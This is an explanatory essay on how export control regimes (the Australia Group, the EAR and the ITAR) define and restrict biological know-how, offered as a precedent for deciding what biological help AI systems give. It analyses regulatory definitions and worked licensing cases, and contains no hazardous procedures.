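# Export Controls on Technology and Technical Data as a Precedent for Restricting Biological Know-How

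## How export controls came to cover knowledge

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge to certain recipients. *Obligations Related to Transfers of CBRN Weapons and Dual-Use Items* (Viterbo, 2022) describes export controls as preventive measures. They mainly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and dual-use items, which are goods, materials and technology with both civilian and military uses. A fermenter is a typical dual-use item in biology, because a vaccine maker uses it to grow cells or microbes and a weapons programme could use it to grow a pathogen.

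### Licences and the four questions

The permission takes the form of an export licence. An exporter applies, and officials review the particular transaction, then grant the licence, grant it with conditions or refuse it. The secretariat of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of countries that agrees common control lists for chemical and biological items, describes licensing as a way of monitoring exports, not an automatic ban. It says a government refuses a licence only when it has a particular concern that someone will divert the item to a weapon.

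An old brochure from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the country's dual-use controls, reduces the exporter's task to four questions: what are you exporting, where is it going, who will receive it, and what will they use it for? Every export control regime uses some version of these questions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, a step-by-step guide within the US rules, shows how the answers combine. A US company that wants to sell a fermenter abroad first checks whether it matches an entry on the government's control list. If it does, the company looks up the entry's reason for control and the destination on a chart of countries. An X in the cell means that the company needs a licence, unless an exception applies. The questions about recipient and purpose apply even to goods that are on no list. For example, the company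 may not knowingly supply ordinary laboratory equipment to a biological weapons project. The current text adds a fifth question, about conduct such as financing or freight forwarding in support of such a project. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, only a relatively small percentage of the exports under its rules need a licence application.

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set out what officials should weigh when reviewing a transfer. Officials consider whether the stated use makes sense for the buyer, whether another government has turned the buyer down, whether the buyer has diverted an earlier shipment, and whether the buyer can store the item securely. They also consider any brokers in the deal, the recipient country's own export controls, and the risk that terrorists could get hold of the item.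 The control list determines which transfers officials review, and their decision then depends mostly on who the buyer is and why they want the item.

### The Australia Group

The Australia Group grew out of the Iran-Iraq war. In early 1984, a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons, in violation of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, and had obtained at least some of the precursor chemicals (the ingredients of the weapons) through legitimate trade. Several governments responded by requiring licences to export such chemicals. The Australia Group's *History* recounts that their rules differed and that it soon became clear buyers were trying to get around them. According to NTI's *Australia Group (AG)*, Australia proposed in April 1985 that these governments meet to align their rules. Fifteen countries and the European Commission attended the first meeting, in Brussels that June.

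At first the Australia Group dealt only with chemistry. In *The Australia Group at 40*, Brockmann (2025) attributes a significant tightening of the chemical controls to the Rabta affair of the late 1980s, when it emerged that a network of Western suppliers had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant.

Controls on biology followed in the early 1990s, after evidence that dual-use materials were being diverted to biological weapons programmes. NTI dates the first steps to 1990 and Brockmann dates the wider scope to 1991, while *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, links the change to what UN weapons inspectors found in Iraq. Those inspectors only began work in 1991, so their findings cannot have prompted the 1990 steps, though they may well have spurred later ones. Controls on manufacturing equipment and its related technology and software came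 later.

The Australia Group now keeps five common control lists. One covers chemical weapons precursors, another covers toxins and the pathogens that infect people or animals, and a third covers plant pathogens. The other two cover dual-use equipment, one for making chemicals (including entire manufacturing facilities) and one for work in biology. Both equipment lists also cover related software and technology.

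The controls cover knowledge through the term "related technology", which means, roughly, the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item.

The Australia Group's *Introduction* states that participants take on no legally binding obligations. They meet in full once a year, usually in Paris, and decide everything by consensus, so a single objection can block a change. A subgroup of licensing and policy officials agrees on most changes to the lists. Between meetings, participants sometimes use a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Brockmann judges that the Group has reached consensus on list changes more consistently than the other export control regimes, although outside observers complain that it is slow to deal with new technologies.

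An agreed change binds exporters only once their government has written it into national law. The guidelines open with a blank for each government's name and leave every licensing decision to that government's "sole and sovereign judgment". The main check on a lenient member is a promise that participants call the no-undercut policy. If one participant has refused an export, another will not license an essentially identical one without first consulting the government that refused. Without that promise, a buyer refused by one government could simply try another country.

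The Australia Group has 42 member countries plus the European Union. Only Mexico (2013) and India (2018) have joined since 2007. Three non-members have declared that they will voluntarily follow the group's guidelines and lists: Kazakhstan in 2015, and Albania and Montenegro in 2025 (Australia Group, 2026). Many others use the lists without making a declaration.

Two major powers, Russia and China, are outside the Group. Russia takes part in the other three multilateral regimes, which deal with missiles, nuclear supplies and conventional arms. China has tabled three UN General Assembly resolutions on the "peaceful uses" of technology, which Brockmann reads as criticism of such regimes. Developing countries have joined in the criticism, objecting that a self-selected group of suppliers deliberates in private and sets rules that affect everyone else's access to technology. The Group's secretariat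 says in its defence that the controls barely affect legitimate trade, but this is hard for outsiders to check because licensing decisions are confidential.

### From goods to know-how

Export controls that cover only goods stop recipients who cannot make the goods themselves but only delay those who can, and a set of drawings or a few weeks of training is often all a recipient needs to start making them. This weakness is worse in biology because organisms multiply. Someone who has a small sample of a pathogen and knows how to grow it does not need to import a large quantity. Knowledge is therefore a good part of the barrier that remains once materials are controlled.

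The Australia Group acted on this in June 2002, adopting measures it presented as directed against terrorist groups as well as states. According to its *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the participants, then 33 countries and the European Commission, agreed to control technology associated with dual-use biological equipment. They also agreed, for the first time, to control "the intangible transfer of information and knowledge" that could serve chemical or biological weapons, meaning transfers in which no object crosses the border. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, gave the example of a company that would need authorisation before sending weapons-relevant technology abroad by telephone or fax.

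The same meeting tightened the controls on goods. It lowered the size at which a fermenter needs an export licence from 100 litres to 20, a change aimed expressly at terrorists, and raised the number of toxins on the biological list from 11 to 19. It also put a catch-all control into the public guidelines. This control applies when an exporter knows, or learns from the authorities, that an unlisted item may be meant for a weapon.

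The control on knowledge was less new than the announcement suggests. A US official told the Arms Control Association that the United States and most other participants already had both catch-all and intangible controls in their national rules. The agreement made this common practice a standard for the whole Group and for anyone who joined later. But no export control regime had previously required such controls of its members.

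The treaty basis, the Biological Weapons Convention, is much older. It opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, and all participants in the Australia Group belong to it. The UN disarmament office's (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises Article III as an undertaking by each party not to transfer biological weapons to anyone, "or in any way assist, encourage or induce anyone" to make or otherwise acquire them. The second half of that undertaking supports controls on knowledge, because someone can assist by explaining, without transferring any object. The Australia Group's guidelines cite Article III at the start, in the same sentence that commits governments to controlling "tangible and intangible transfers".

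UNODA's word "anyone" is slightly broader than the treaty's wording. The clause on assistance prohibits helping states, groups of states and international organisations, but does not mention private persons. The treaty's members have closed that gap by interpretation. A United Nations paper from their 2011 review conference reaffirms that Article III covers any recipient at international, national or sub-national level, and calls on all parties to adopt effective national export controls. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 out of concern about terrorists, created the first international legal requirement for states to have adequate export controls, whether or not they belong to a regime like the Australia Group.

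Article III gives governments a duty but no test for telling a lecture on fermentation from help with a weapon. But Article X of the same treaty requires parties to avoid hampering each other's economic and technological development. The guidelines are meant to satisfy both articles with a promise not to impede trade or cooperation "that could not contribute to" chemical or biological weapons or terrorism. Read literally, that promise protects very little, because much ordinary microbiology could contribute to a weapon if the wrong person learned it. Any protection for open science under these rules therefore has to come from narrower definitions and explicit exemptions in national law.

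### Two sets of American rules

Agreements that the Australia Group reaches in Paris become binding on companies and universities through national regulations. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Implementation of the Understandings Reached at the June 2002 Australia Group* (2003) on 10 June 2003, a year after the Group's meeting. This final rule wrote the Group's decisions into American regulations, effective the same day.

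BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), often called the dual-use rules. Dual-use items are their core, but they extend to any item that warrants control and that no other agency controls exclusively, including purely civilian goods and some military ones. A second body of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), covers weapons and other military items. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the ITAR under the Arms Export Control Act (U.S. Department of State, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2022). Both bodies of rules cover information as well as objects. The term for this information is "technology" in the EAR and "technical data" in the ITAR.

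The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774—Commerce Control List Order of Review* sets the order in which an exporter checks two lists to find out which rules apply. The US Munitions List, which belongs to the ITAR, comes first. If it describes the item, the ITAR apply. If not, and if no other agency has exclusive control, the exporter turns to the EAR's Commerce Control List. That list has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and five product groups, lettered A to E. Each entry's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) begins with its category number and group letter. In 1E001, for instance, the 1 stands for the category that includes microorganisms and toxins, and the E for technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is labelled EAR99. It can usually be exported without a licence, though not to a forbidden recipient or for a forbidden purpose.

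Exporters do this sorting themselves, and a mistake does not excuse exporting without a required licence. They can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify an item for them. If they are unsure whether an item falls under the ITAR or the EAR, they can file a commodity jurisdiction request to settle which department has licensing authority (BIS, *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request*). The EAR ordinarily covers the biological items on the Australia Group's lists.

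The rules are very long. BIS defends the length by arguing that precise technical criteria let exporters work out their own position in most cases, whereas broader, more subjective criteria would leave them dependent on officials' interpretations. That is a good argument for a 20-litre threshold, which anyone can check. It is much less clear that an explanation, a training course or a page of advice can be defined as precisely. The EAR cover all three, and even an oral briefing to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.

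Companies that offer AI systems to the public now face a version of the same problem. A student, a vaccine developer and a would-be poisoner can all type the same question about growing a bacterium. Before sending anything, an exporter is supposed to know what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. An AI company knows what information the person wants but often has little evidence about the rest. At its June 2026 meeting, the Australia Group discussed artificial intelligence and noted "both its benefits and risks", but announced no measures. Existing export controls are arguably the longest-running attempt to restrict know-how while leaving science open, and governments have had decades to find out which of their distinctions work in practice. What can AI companies learn from those distinctions about what biological help an AI system should give, and to whom?

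## What the rules count as controlled know-how

A history of anthrax and a protocol for growing it both concern an organism on the control lists, but only the protocol is likely to need an export licence. The difference comes from the definition of "technology". The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) defines it as "specific information necessary" for the development, production or use of a product. Roughly, development is all the work before manufacture, production is manufacture, and use is running and repairing the finished item.

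"Product" could mean anything, so a separate clause narrows the control to technology "directly associated with" the pathogens, toxins and equipment on the Group's lists. The control therefore covers only specific information that someone needs for the development, production or use of a listed item. Even then, it does not apply to information in the public domain, basic scientific research or the minimum information needed for a patent application.

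The list does not define "specific" or "necessary", and neither word is easy to apply. Growing a listed bacterium requires knowing how to sterilise a flask, but so does growing yeast, so that knowledge is necessary but not specific. A technique that doubles the yield of a listed toxin is specific, but on a literal reading it is not necessary if a slower method also works. The control would then miss some of the know-how most useful to a weapons programme. Officials are unlikely to accept that reading, but the text leaves room for it. Many entries in the EAR address the problem by using the word "required", which covers only the portion of technology peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that the entry controls.

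### Documents and help

The Australia Group's definition of technology covers technical data and technical assistance. Technical data is recorded information, such as plans, diagrams, formulae, manuals and written instructions. Technical assistance is help from another person, such as instruction, training or consulting, and it includes oral help. The two can overlap, as when an engineer brings a manual to a training session, but a consultant can also transfer controlled technology without any documents. The definition of technical assistance also mentions "skills" and "working knowledge", which people often pass on by demonstration without putting them into words.

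American rules use some of the same terms with different meanings. In the table, a defense article is an item on the ITAR's US Munitions List.

| | Australia Group | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General name for the information | Technology | Technology | Technical data |
| Link to the item | Specific and necessary | Necessary | Required |
| Manuals and plans | Technical data | Technology | Technical data |
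| Spoken help | Technical assistance | Technology | Defense service, and technical data if the speaker reveals any |
| Software | Separate category | Separate category | Technical data, if directly related to a defense article |

The EAR have no separate term for help. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's technology security agency, gives their definition of technology, which covers information in any tangible or intangible form, including oral communications. SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, a guide from a US physics laboratory, also lists information gained by visual inspection. A visiting engineer could therefore receive technology by looking closely at a production line.

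Earlier EAR wording, which still appears on the University of Washington's *Technology* page, matched the Australia Group's definition and named technical assistance. The current wording drops "technical assistance" and the word "specific", but a spoken explanation still counts because it is an oral communication. The test under the EAR definition is whether information passes, so a technician who repairs a fermenter behind a closed door and explains nothing has arguably transferred no technology.

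The ITAR's main definition of controlled know-how is in *§ 120.33 Technical data* of the US federal regulations (eCFR). Technical data is information required to design, produce, operate, repair or modify a defense article, or to carry out several related activities. The term also covers classified information about defense articles, inventions under a government secrecy order, and software directly related to defense articles. It excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", as well as basic marketing information and general descriptions of a system.

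### Defense services

The ITAR control help under a term of its own, "defense service". According to eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service*, a person provides one by doing any of the following for foreigners, in the United States or abroad:

- giving assistance, including training, in the design, production, repair, use or destruction of a defense article, or in a number of similar activities;
- supplying controlled technical data;
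- giving military training to foreign units and forces, whether regular or irregular, including informal instruction, correspondence courses and military advice.

The clause on assistance does not mention technical data, so as written it covers even the technician who works behind a closed door, provided that the machine is a defense article and the customer is foreign. The clause on military training is broader. Brown University's *Defense Services*, a compliance page for its faculty, warns that using even public-domain information or the results of fundamental research to train or aid a foreign military unit falls under the definition of a defense service. Teaching a foreign army from a published textbook can therefore need the State Department's approval, even though anyone may publish or export the book.

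Under the ITAR's licensing rules, reproduced in Lexaris' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, an exporter may not use a licence for technical data to provide technical assistance unless the State Department's DDTC has approved it. A company licensed to send a set of drawings would need to check for that approval before its engineers answer questions about them.

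The State Department (2024) proposed a revised definition in July 2024. According to the National Law Review, the new text would clarify that assistance includes "training or consulting" and would remove the separate clause on supplying technical data. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reported that the proposal drew at least 27 public comments and that a final rule was still only planned in September 2025. The eCFR text from June 2026 still had the old definition.

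Export controls covered conversational help well before chatbots. The Australia Group agreed to control intangible transfers in 2002, and its definition of export covers technology sent by telephone. In January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT's release, DDTC published 14 answers to common questions about Americans who provide defense services abroad. The guidance covered assistance to foreign entities as well as the supply of technical data, according to the trade journal WorldECR (2020). Regulators had long accepted that answering questions can transfer as much know-how as handing over a document, and sometimes more, because the answers fit the recipient's problem. They presumably had human helpers in mind, and whether an AI model's answer counts is a separate legal question.

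### What makes a biological agent military

American export law controls most dangerous pathogens, including ordinary anthrax bacteria, under the EAR rather than as military items. Category XIV of the US Munitions List, which covers chemical agents, biological agents and associated equipment, applies to a biological agent only after someone has altered it in ways that would make it more useful as a weapon.

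The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) controls two kinds of biological agent. The first is a genetically modified version of any of twelve named agents, including those that cause anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. The modification must not occur in nature, and it must be known or reasonably expected to help the agent survive in the environment or overcome defences such as detection, immunity and medical treatment. The second is any agent on the Commerce Department's list that has been physically processed or formulated in certain ways, with a similar known or expected gain. Weakened strains that can no longer cause disease are exempt.

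The old rule covered agents that someone had modified in order to increase their capacity to cause casualties or damage. The new rule depends on what the modification does, so a scientist with a harmless aim can create a military item. Two commenters asked the State Department to focus on the intent of the research, but it refused because it wanted to avoid controls based on intent or end use. It also refused to exempt research funded by civilian health and agriculture agencies.

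Four commenters objected that researchers do not normally test for these properties and might have to start just to avoid breaking the law. The department responded by limiting the rule to effects that are known or reasonably expected. The test therefore depends again on the researcher's state of mind, though on knowledge rather than motive. The compromise is sensible, but it makes the rule less precise than a limit on a fermenter's volume, because two competent virologists can disagree about what a mutation is likely to do.

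Another commenter argued that the biological part of the category was empty because the Biological Weapons Convention would forbid any export the department might license. The department replied that the convention permits work on countermeasures for protective purposes. So even weaponised strains can have legitimate recipients, and case-by-case licensing makes more sense than a flat ban. Category XIV also covers some protective items, including certain vaccines and detection materials that only the Defense Department has funded.

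Information about these agents is also controlled more tightly than ordinary biological technology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, explain that the ITAR require government authorisation for virtually any export of technical data to a foreign person. The ITAR exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. Under the EAR, by contrast, an exporter can send certain biological technology to Australia Group countries without a licence.

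Items on the munitions list are treated more strictly because the U.S. Department of State reserves the list for items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage and for weapons with an inherently military function. A vaccine company and a university have many ordinary reasons to share information about a natural pathogen with foreign colleagues, and far fewer to share a method for making one resist treatment. The list's narrow scope also makes it much easier to defend allowing almost no exceptions. When a commenter objected that the revised Category XIV would bring technical data and research under the ITAR, the department answered in the 2016 rule that this was appropriate because it had narrowed the category to specific weaponised agents.

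The most recent ITAR revisions left Category XIV's paragraph on biological agents unchanged. In August 2025 the U.S. Department of State added several nerve agents to the category and changed its entries on protective coatings and defoliants. The department issued two more ITAR rules on 18 September 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, one narrows the controls on certain uncrewed underwater vehicles and the other clarifies the policy on refusing licences. No known proposal from autumn 2026 would change Category XIV.

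### Samples, software and instruments

The rules distinguish technology from related physical and digital items. A vial of a listed pathogen is a good, even though anyone with a sequencing machine can read the pathogen's genome. Permission to export the vial does not cover explaining how to grow the pathogen. Under the Australia Group list, however, a government's approval to export a listed machine also covers the minimum technology that the same customer needs to install, operate, maintain or repair it.

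Software is a separate category in the Australia Group's lists, and participants control it only where an entry specifically mentions it. The biological equipment list has one such entry, dating from 2021, which covers software for nucleic acid synthesizers and assemblers, machines that build strands of DNA or RNA to order. The machines are on the list if they are at least partly automated and designed to make continuous strands of more than 500 bases, the chemical letters of the genetic code. The software is on the list if it was designed for those machines and is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". A functional genetic element is a stretch of DNA or RNA, such as a gene, that does something in a cell.

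A program must meet both parts of that description to be controlled. One that only designs sequences on a laptop seems to fall outside the entry, because it builds nothing. So does a program for a machine that can make only shorter strands. The list also exempts software in the public domain and ordinary retail software that customers can install without much help. That leaves a small set of programs that take a user from a digital file to a physical molecule.

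It makes sense to treat synthesizer software separately from a manual. Someone using a manual still has to understand the information and do the work, while the software does part of the work and lets its user get the same result with less knowledge. A definition of technology that covers only information does not obviously cover this kind of help.

In January 2025, the United States extended its controls to an earlier stage of the process, the collection of biological data. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) announced controls on two kinds of laboratory instrument: advanced flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure many features of individual cells at once, and certain mass spectrometers specially designed for studying proteins on a large scale. These instruments do not make pathogens, but BIS was concerned about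 the large, detailed datasets they produce, which researchers can analyse, increasingly with AI, to work out how molecules, cells and organisms function. BIS said that certain countries were pursuing such techniques for military advantage.

The definition of technology would have been poorly suited to this purpose. It covers information needed for a particular listed item, and a dataset on thousands of human proteins is not tied to any such item. Nobody can yet know which discoveries in it will matter to a weapon. BIS therefore controlled the machines, which are easy to describe, although this burdens a great deal of medical research that uses the same machines. It reduced that burden with licence exceptions for certain destinations. BIS issued the controls as an interim final rule, which took effect immediately while the agency invited public comments. The Australia Group's list of October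 2025 includes neither kind of instrument.

### The definitions applied to four cases

Some laboratory manuals are controlled and others are not. A published handbook of microbiology is in the public domain, so the controls on technology do not apply to it. A company's unpublished instructions for producing a listed toxin are clearly technical data. The Australia Group list covers fermenters of 20 litres or more, so the operating manual for a 10-litre model is outside it. Unpublished instructions for growing a listed pathogen in that fermenter may well be covered, however, because they relate to the pathogen as well as the machine.

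Suppose a foreign customer who bought a 50-litre fermenter under a licence calls the manufacturer because the temperature control has failed. The engineer's advice is technical assistance, and the original approval covers it as long as the engineer gives only the minimum needed for the repair. If the customer then asks how to get a better yield of a listed bacterium, the approval does not cover the answer, because the question is now about producing a pathogen rather than repairing a machine. The engineer may not notice the change, since the caller and the machine are the same and the second question sounds like more customer service.

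A genome sequence is the hardest case to classify. If it is in a public database, the technology controls do not apply to it. An unpublished sequence of a listed virus is specific, but whether it is necessary for producing the virus depends on the method. A laboratory with a live sample can grow more without reading the genome, whereas one building the virus from synthetic DNA needs the sequence to start. As synthesis becomes easier, the sequence looks more like a production instruction.

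The closest thing to guidance is a note to Category XIV, which exempts genetic elements and nucleic acid sequences that cannot direct the production of an infectious or otherwise working form of the agent. One commenter worried that the rule might cover DNA that encodes Ebola's outer protein, which laboratories use to coat harmless viruses. The State Department disagreed, citing this note and the requirement of a harmful modification. The note seems written for physical DNA and RNA, so it does not settle whether a computer file is controlled. But its test, whether the sequence could yield a working agent, would be reasonable for files too, and much better than asking which organism the sequence came from.

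A general lecture on how bacteria grow is the easiest case under the ITAR, which expressly exclude commonly taught principles. The Australia Group's list has no matching exclusion for teaching, but the lecture is uncontrolled there because its content is too general to count as specific information about a listed item, or because it is already public. That protection depends on what the lecturer says rather than on the teaching setting. If an audience member afterwards describes a failing culture of a listed organism and asks what to change, a detailed answer drawn from the lecturer's unpublished experience could be technical assistance.

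## Development, production and use: dividing know-how by activity

Under the EAR, a supplier can normally explain how to run a 50-litre fermenter without a licence, but may need a licence to explain how to build the same fermenter. The requirements differ because the two explanations would help with different activities.

The EAR sort know-how into three activities, which BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, the glossary of the regulations, defines as follows:

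- Development covers all stages before serial production, such as design research, design concepts, prototypes, pilot production schemes and layouts.
- Production covers all stages of making the item, such as product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance.
- Use means "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing".

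These terms come from the factory and suit a fermenter much better than a bacterium, since nobody installs or overhauls bacteria. BIS's undated guidance document, *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, comes closest to translating them for laboratories. It classifies information on how to grow, maintain or quality-check a pathogen under "development" or "production". Keeping a fermenter in working order therefore counts as use, while keeping a culture alive counts as producing the organism, presumably because a living culture keeps multiplying.

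Designing a modified pathogen would presumably count as development. Under a glossary note, changing the design of an existing item creates a new item, and know-how for the changed design is development or production technology for that new item. The note applies easily to a virus with an edited genome, although the drafters evidently had machines in mind.

### Five entries for biology

BIS names five main entries on the Commerce Control List that biology researchers should check. Four of them combine one or more of the three activities with a type of listed item, and the fifth adds disposal.

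| | Development | Production | Use | Disposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed pathogens, toxins and genetic elements | 1E001 | 1E001 | None | 1E351 |
| Listed biological equipment | 2E001 | 2E002 | 2E301 | None |

1E001 matters most to biologists. As of August 2026, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, it covers technology for developing or producing listed human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, their genetic elements and certain genetically modified organisms. BIS says nobody needs a licence if the methods for growing a pathogen are public and the laboratory will publish its research. It says 1E001 might apply if the laboratory is working on a sensitive biodefence project, has to submit its papers for review before publication and uses proprietary or non-standard methods that are not in the scientific literature.

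The entry excludes technology for vaccines and for medical and diagnostic kits. But the General Technology Note, which governs all these entries, keeps know-how for a controlled product under control even when someone applies it to a product with lighter controls. An unpublished method peculiar to growing a listed virus therefore stays within 1E001 even if the goal is to make a vaccine.

1E351, on disposal, covers very little. Laboratories destroy most biological agents with chemicals or in an autoclave (a pressurised steam steriliser), and these techniques are public. That presumably leaves only unpublished know-how about destroying agents on an industrial scale.

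2E001 and 2E002 concern people who design or build equipment. The biological equipment includes high-containment laboratories, fermenters of 20 litres or more, certain separators and dryers, and DNA synthesizers. BIS gives the example of technical data for constructing a listed cross-flow filter, a device that separates microbes from liquid. A biologist who only owns such a filter probably doesn't know how to make one.

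Since these entries refer back to the equipment list, any delay in updating that list also delays the control on know-how. The Australia Group's entry for DNA synthesizers starts at 500 bases, but the American list of August 2026 still started at 1,500 and covered only machines with error rates below 5%. The Group's controls therefore cover know-how for building a 1,000-base machine, but the American entries do not.

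Entry 2E301 covers the use of listed equipment, but BIS interprets "use" so narrowly that the entry rarely applies to researchers. None of the five entries covers the use of a pathogen, although a weapons programme has to do more than grow one. Other rules fill much of this gap: the equipment list includes certain aircraft spraying systems, the ITAR cover weaponised agents, and catch-all controls apply to people who knowingly help with a weapon. The Australia Group's definition of technology includes the "use" of a listed pathogen, but the Group defines "use" in the same mechanical terms, which describe hardly anything a person does with a pathogen.

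Whether know-how counts as development or production makes little practical difference in biology, because 1E001 covers both and the licence requirements for biological equipment are the same under 2E001 and 2E002. The important distinction is between making an item and using it. BIS made this distinction again in January 2025, when it listed the cell-analysis and protein-analysis instruments described earlier. According to *Biological Controls*, a presentation by BIS officials Curtin, Johnston and Gonzalez, the accompanying technology entry, 3E069, covers developing and producing the instruments but does not mention using them.

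Even know-how that falls within an entry may not need a licence. Curtin and colleagues explain that BIS moved most of the technology for biological agents under 1E001 and 1E351 to a less strict licence column in December 2023, so exporters can share it with Australia Group countries without a licence. Technology for two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, stayed in the stricter column.

### What "required" leaves out

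The General Technology Note controls only technology that is "required" for development, production or use, meaning the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

BIS explains "required" technology with the example of an electronic product that needs a licence if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Techniques A, B and C together can make a version that reaches at most 399 MHz, and adding techniques D and E allows it to reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are "required" technology, because A, B and C can also make a product that is not controlled. This definition is much narrower than the everyday meaning of "required", since the manufacturer uses all five techniques to make the controlled product.

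The same reasoning works well for fermenters, which are controlled from 20 litres upwards. Suppose a company makes a 15-litre model and a 50-litre model with the same steel, pumps and seals. The required technology is only the extra know-how the company needs to build a working fermenter at or above the 20-litre threshold, not the know-how that gets it as far as the 15-litre model.

Required technology is harder to identify for pathogens, because the list sets no performance level for an organism such as the anthrax bacterium. For such items, BIS takes the controlled characteristics from an ordinary dictionary definition. In its example of a military aircraft, any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use is required, "regardless of significance". By that logic, the anthrax bacterium's controlled characteristic is being that species. Required technology would therefore include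 a minor technique that works only for that species but exclude a powerful method for growing any bacterium in bulk.

The "required" test therefore selects distinctive know-how, which is not always the most dangerous. A novice may get far more help from general laboratory skill than from a detail about one species. Controlling general skill would bring most of microbiology under licence, which is a good reason to leave it free. But leaving it free means that the test cannot be used to measure how much an explanation would help someone make a weapon.

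BIS reads the word "necessary" in the definition of technology broadly enough to include improved methods. It gives research into novel synthetic pathways for thiodiglycol, a listed chemical weapons precursor, as an example of 1E001 technology. Manufacturers can already make thiodiglycol, so a new route is not strictly necessary, but it is peculiar to making that chemical, which is apparently enough.

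### Why teaching someone to run a fermenter is normally free

BIS counts information as "use" technology only if it covers all six elements of the definition: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Researchers typically operate and maintain a fermenter and perhaps repair it, so what they learn does not meet the definition. BIS adds that operating manuals are usually public.

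The text of the definition does not force this reading. It joins six activities with "and", which could also mean that each of them is a use, just as a shop that sells "apples, pears and plums" will sell a customer one plum. BIS had settled the matter through guidance by February 2013, when a web archive captured *Deemed exports FAQs*, an older BIS page that required all six elements.

Elsewhere on the list, BIS controls operating instructions by themselves. Entry 1E607 covers technology for military-type items such as tear gases and materials for detecting chemical weapons. It lists the elements of use, joined by "or". According to a note in the glossary, only the elements that an entry lists fall under it, so know-how about operation alone can be controlled for these items. Instruction in operating a chemical detector can therefore be controlled even when similar instruction for a fermenter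 is not.

Under a literal reading of the six-element rule, a supplier could teach a visitor to install, run, maintain, repair and overhaul a listed fermenter without releasing any "use" technology, as long as the lessons left out refurbishing. This is an odd result, because knowing how to run the machine would matter much more to a weapons programme than knowing how to refurbish it.

A rule of thumb in the newer guidance better explains the policy. If know-how would not help someone improve the design of a machine or copy it, BIS considers it likely to be EAR99, the label for items that match no entry. BIS's concern, then, is that a recipient could make the machine without buying one. Controls on equipment know-how protect the controls on the equipment itself, while 1E001 addresses what an operator might grow in it. As with the repair call described earlier, a lesson in running the machine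 becomes production technology once the trainer explains an unpublished method for growing a listed bacterium in it.

On the older page, this rule of thumb also required that operating the machine have no direct relation to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or a missile. The newer version omits that condition. The law has probably not changed, because the catch-all controls still apply to weapons purposes, but someone who reads only the newer version could conclude that operating advice is uncontrolled whoever asks for it.

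The Australia Group lists the same six elements but ends with "overhaul or refurbishing", so any one of them is enough. Unpublished instructions for running a listed fermenter are therefore controlled technology. Most buyers would notice no difference between the two wordings, since the Group's approval for a machine already covers the know-how needed to run it.

People who are not the approved customer would notice a difference between national rules. Suppose a visiting scientist wants to learn to run a listed fermenter but has not bought one. An American laboratory can normally teach the visitor without a licence. In a country that had copied the Group's wording into its law and read it literally, a laboratory would need permission if the lesson went beyond public information. The Group asks its participants to control technology only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so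 both countries could say they were following the common list.

The "or" wording fits the risk more closely, since a person who can run a fermenter can grow organisms in it. BIS's reading is much more practical, because brewers, vaccine makers and university departments all teach people to run fermenters. Restricting that teaching would burden thousands of ordinary users to withhold a skill that a determined person could learn almost anywhere.

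### BIS's worked examples

BIS ends its guidance with a quiz about deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The rules treat each release as an export to that person's country. The table combines the quiz with the examples from earlier in the guidance.

| Situation | Activity | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university studies vectors for the typhoid bacterium and publishes its results | Research on a listed agent | Free | This is fundamental research |
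| A university studies the anthrax bacterium under restrictions on publication | Research on a listed agent | May need a licence | The restrictions mean that it is not fundamental research |
| A company gives a university proprietary technology and forbids publication | Supplying know-how | May need a licence before a foreign national receives it | The technology remains proprietary |
| A laboratory destroys cultures in an autoclave | Disposal | Free | The technique is public |
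| An engineer shares unpublished data for constructing a listed filter | Developing or producing equipment | May need a licence | 2E001 or 2E002 applies |
| A foreign researcher runs listed equipment | Operation | Free | Operation is only one of the six elements of use |
| A foreign customer buys listed equipment and learns to run it in the United States | Operation | Free | Operating lessons are not use technology |
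| A foreign researcher works in a high-containment laboratory | Being present | Free | Entering a building releases no technology |
| A foreign researcher handles a listed pathogen | Access to material | Depends on what colleagues explain | Access is not a release of technology |
| A university sends a listed pathogen to a foreign research partner | Exporting a good | May need a licence, depending on the country | The research exemption covers only technology and software |

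The high-containment answer has limits, because visual inspection can release technology. A visitor learns nothing controlled by walking through the laboratory, but might by studying an unpublished production set-up.

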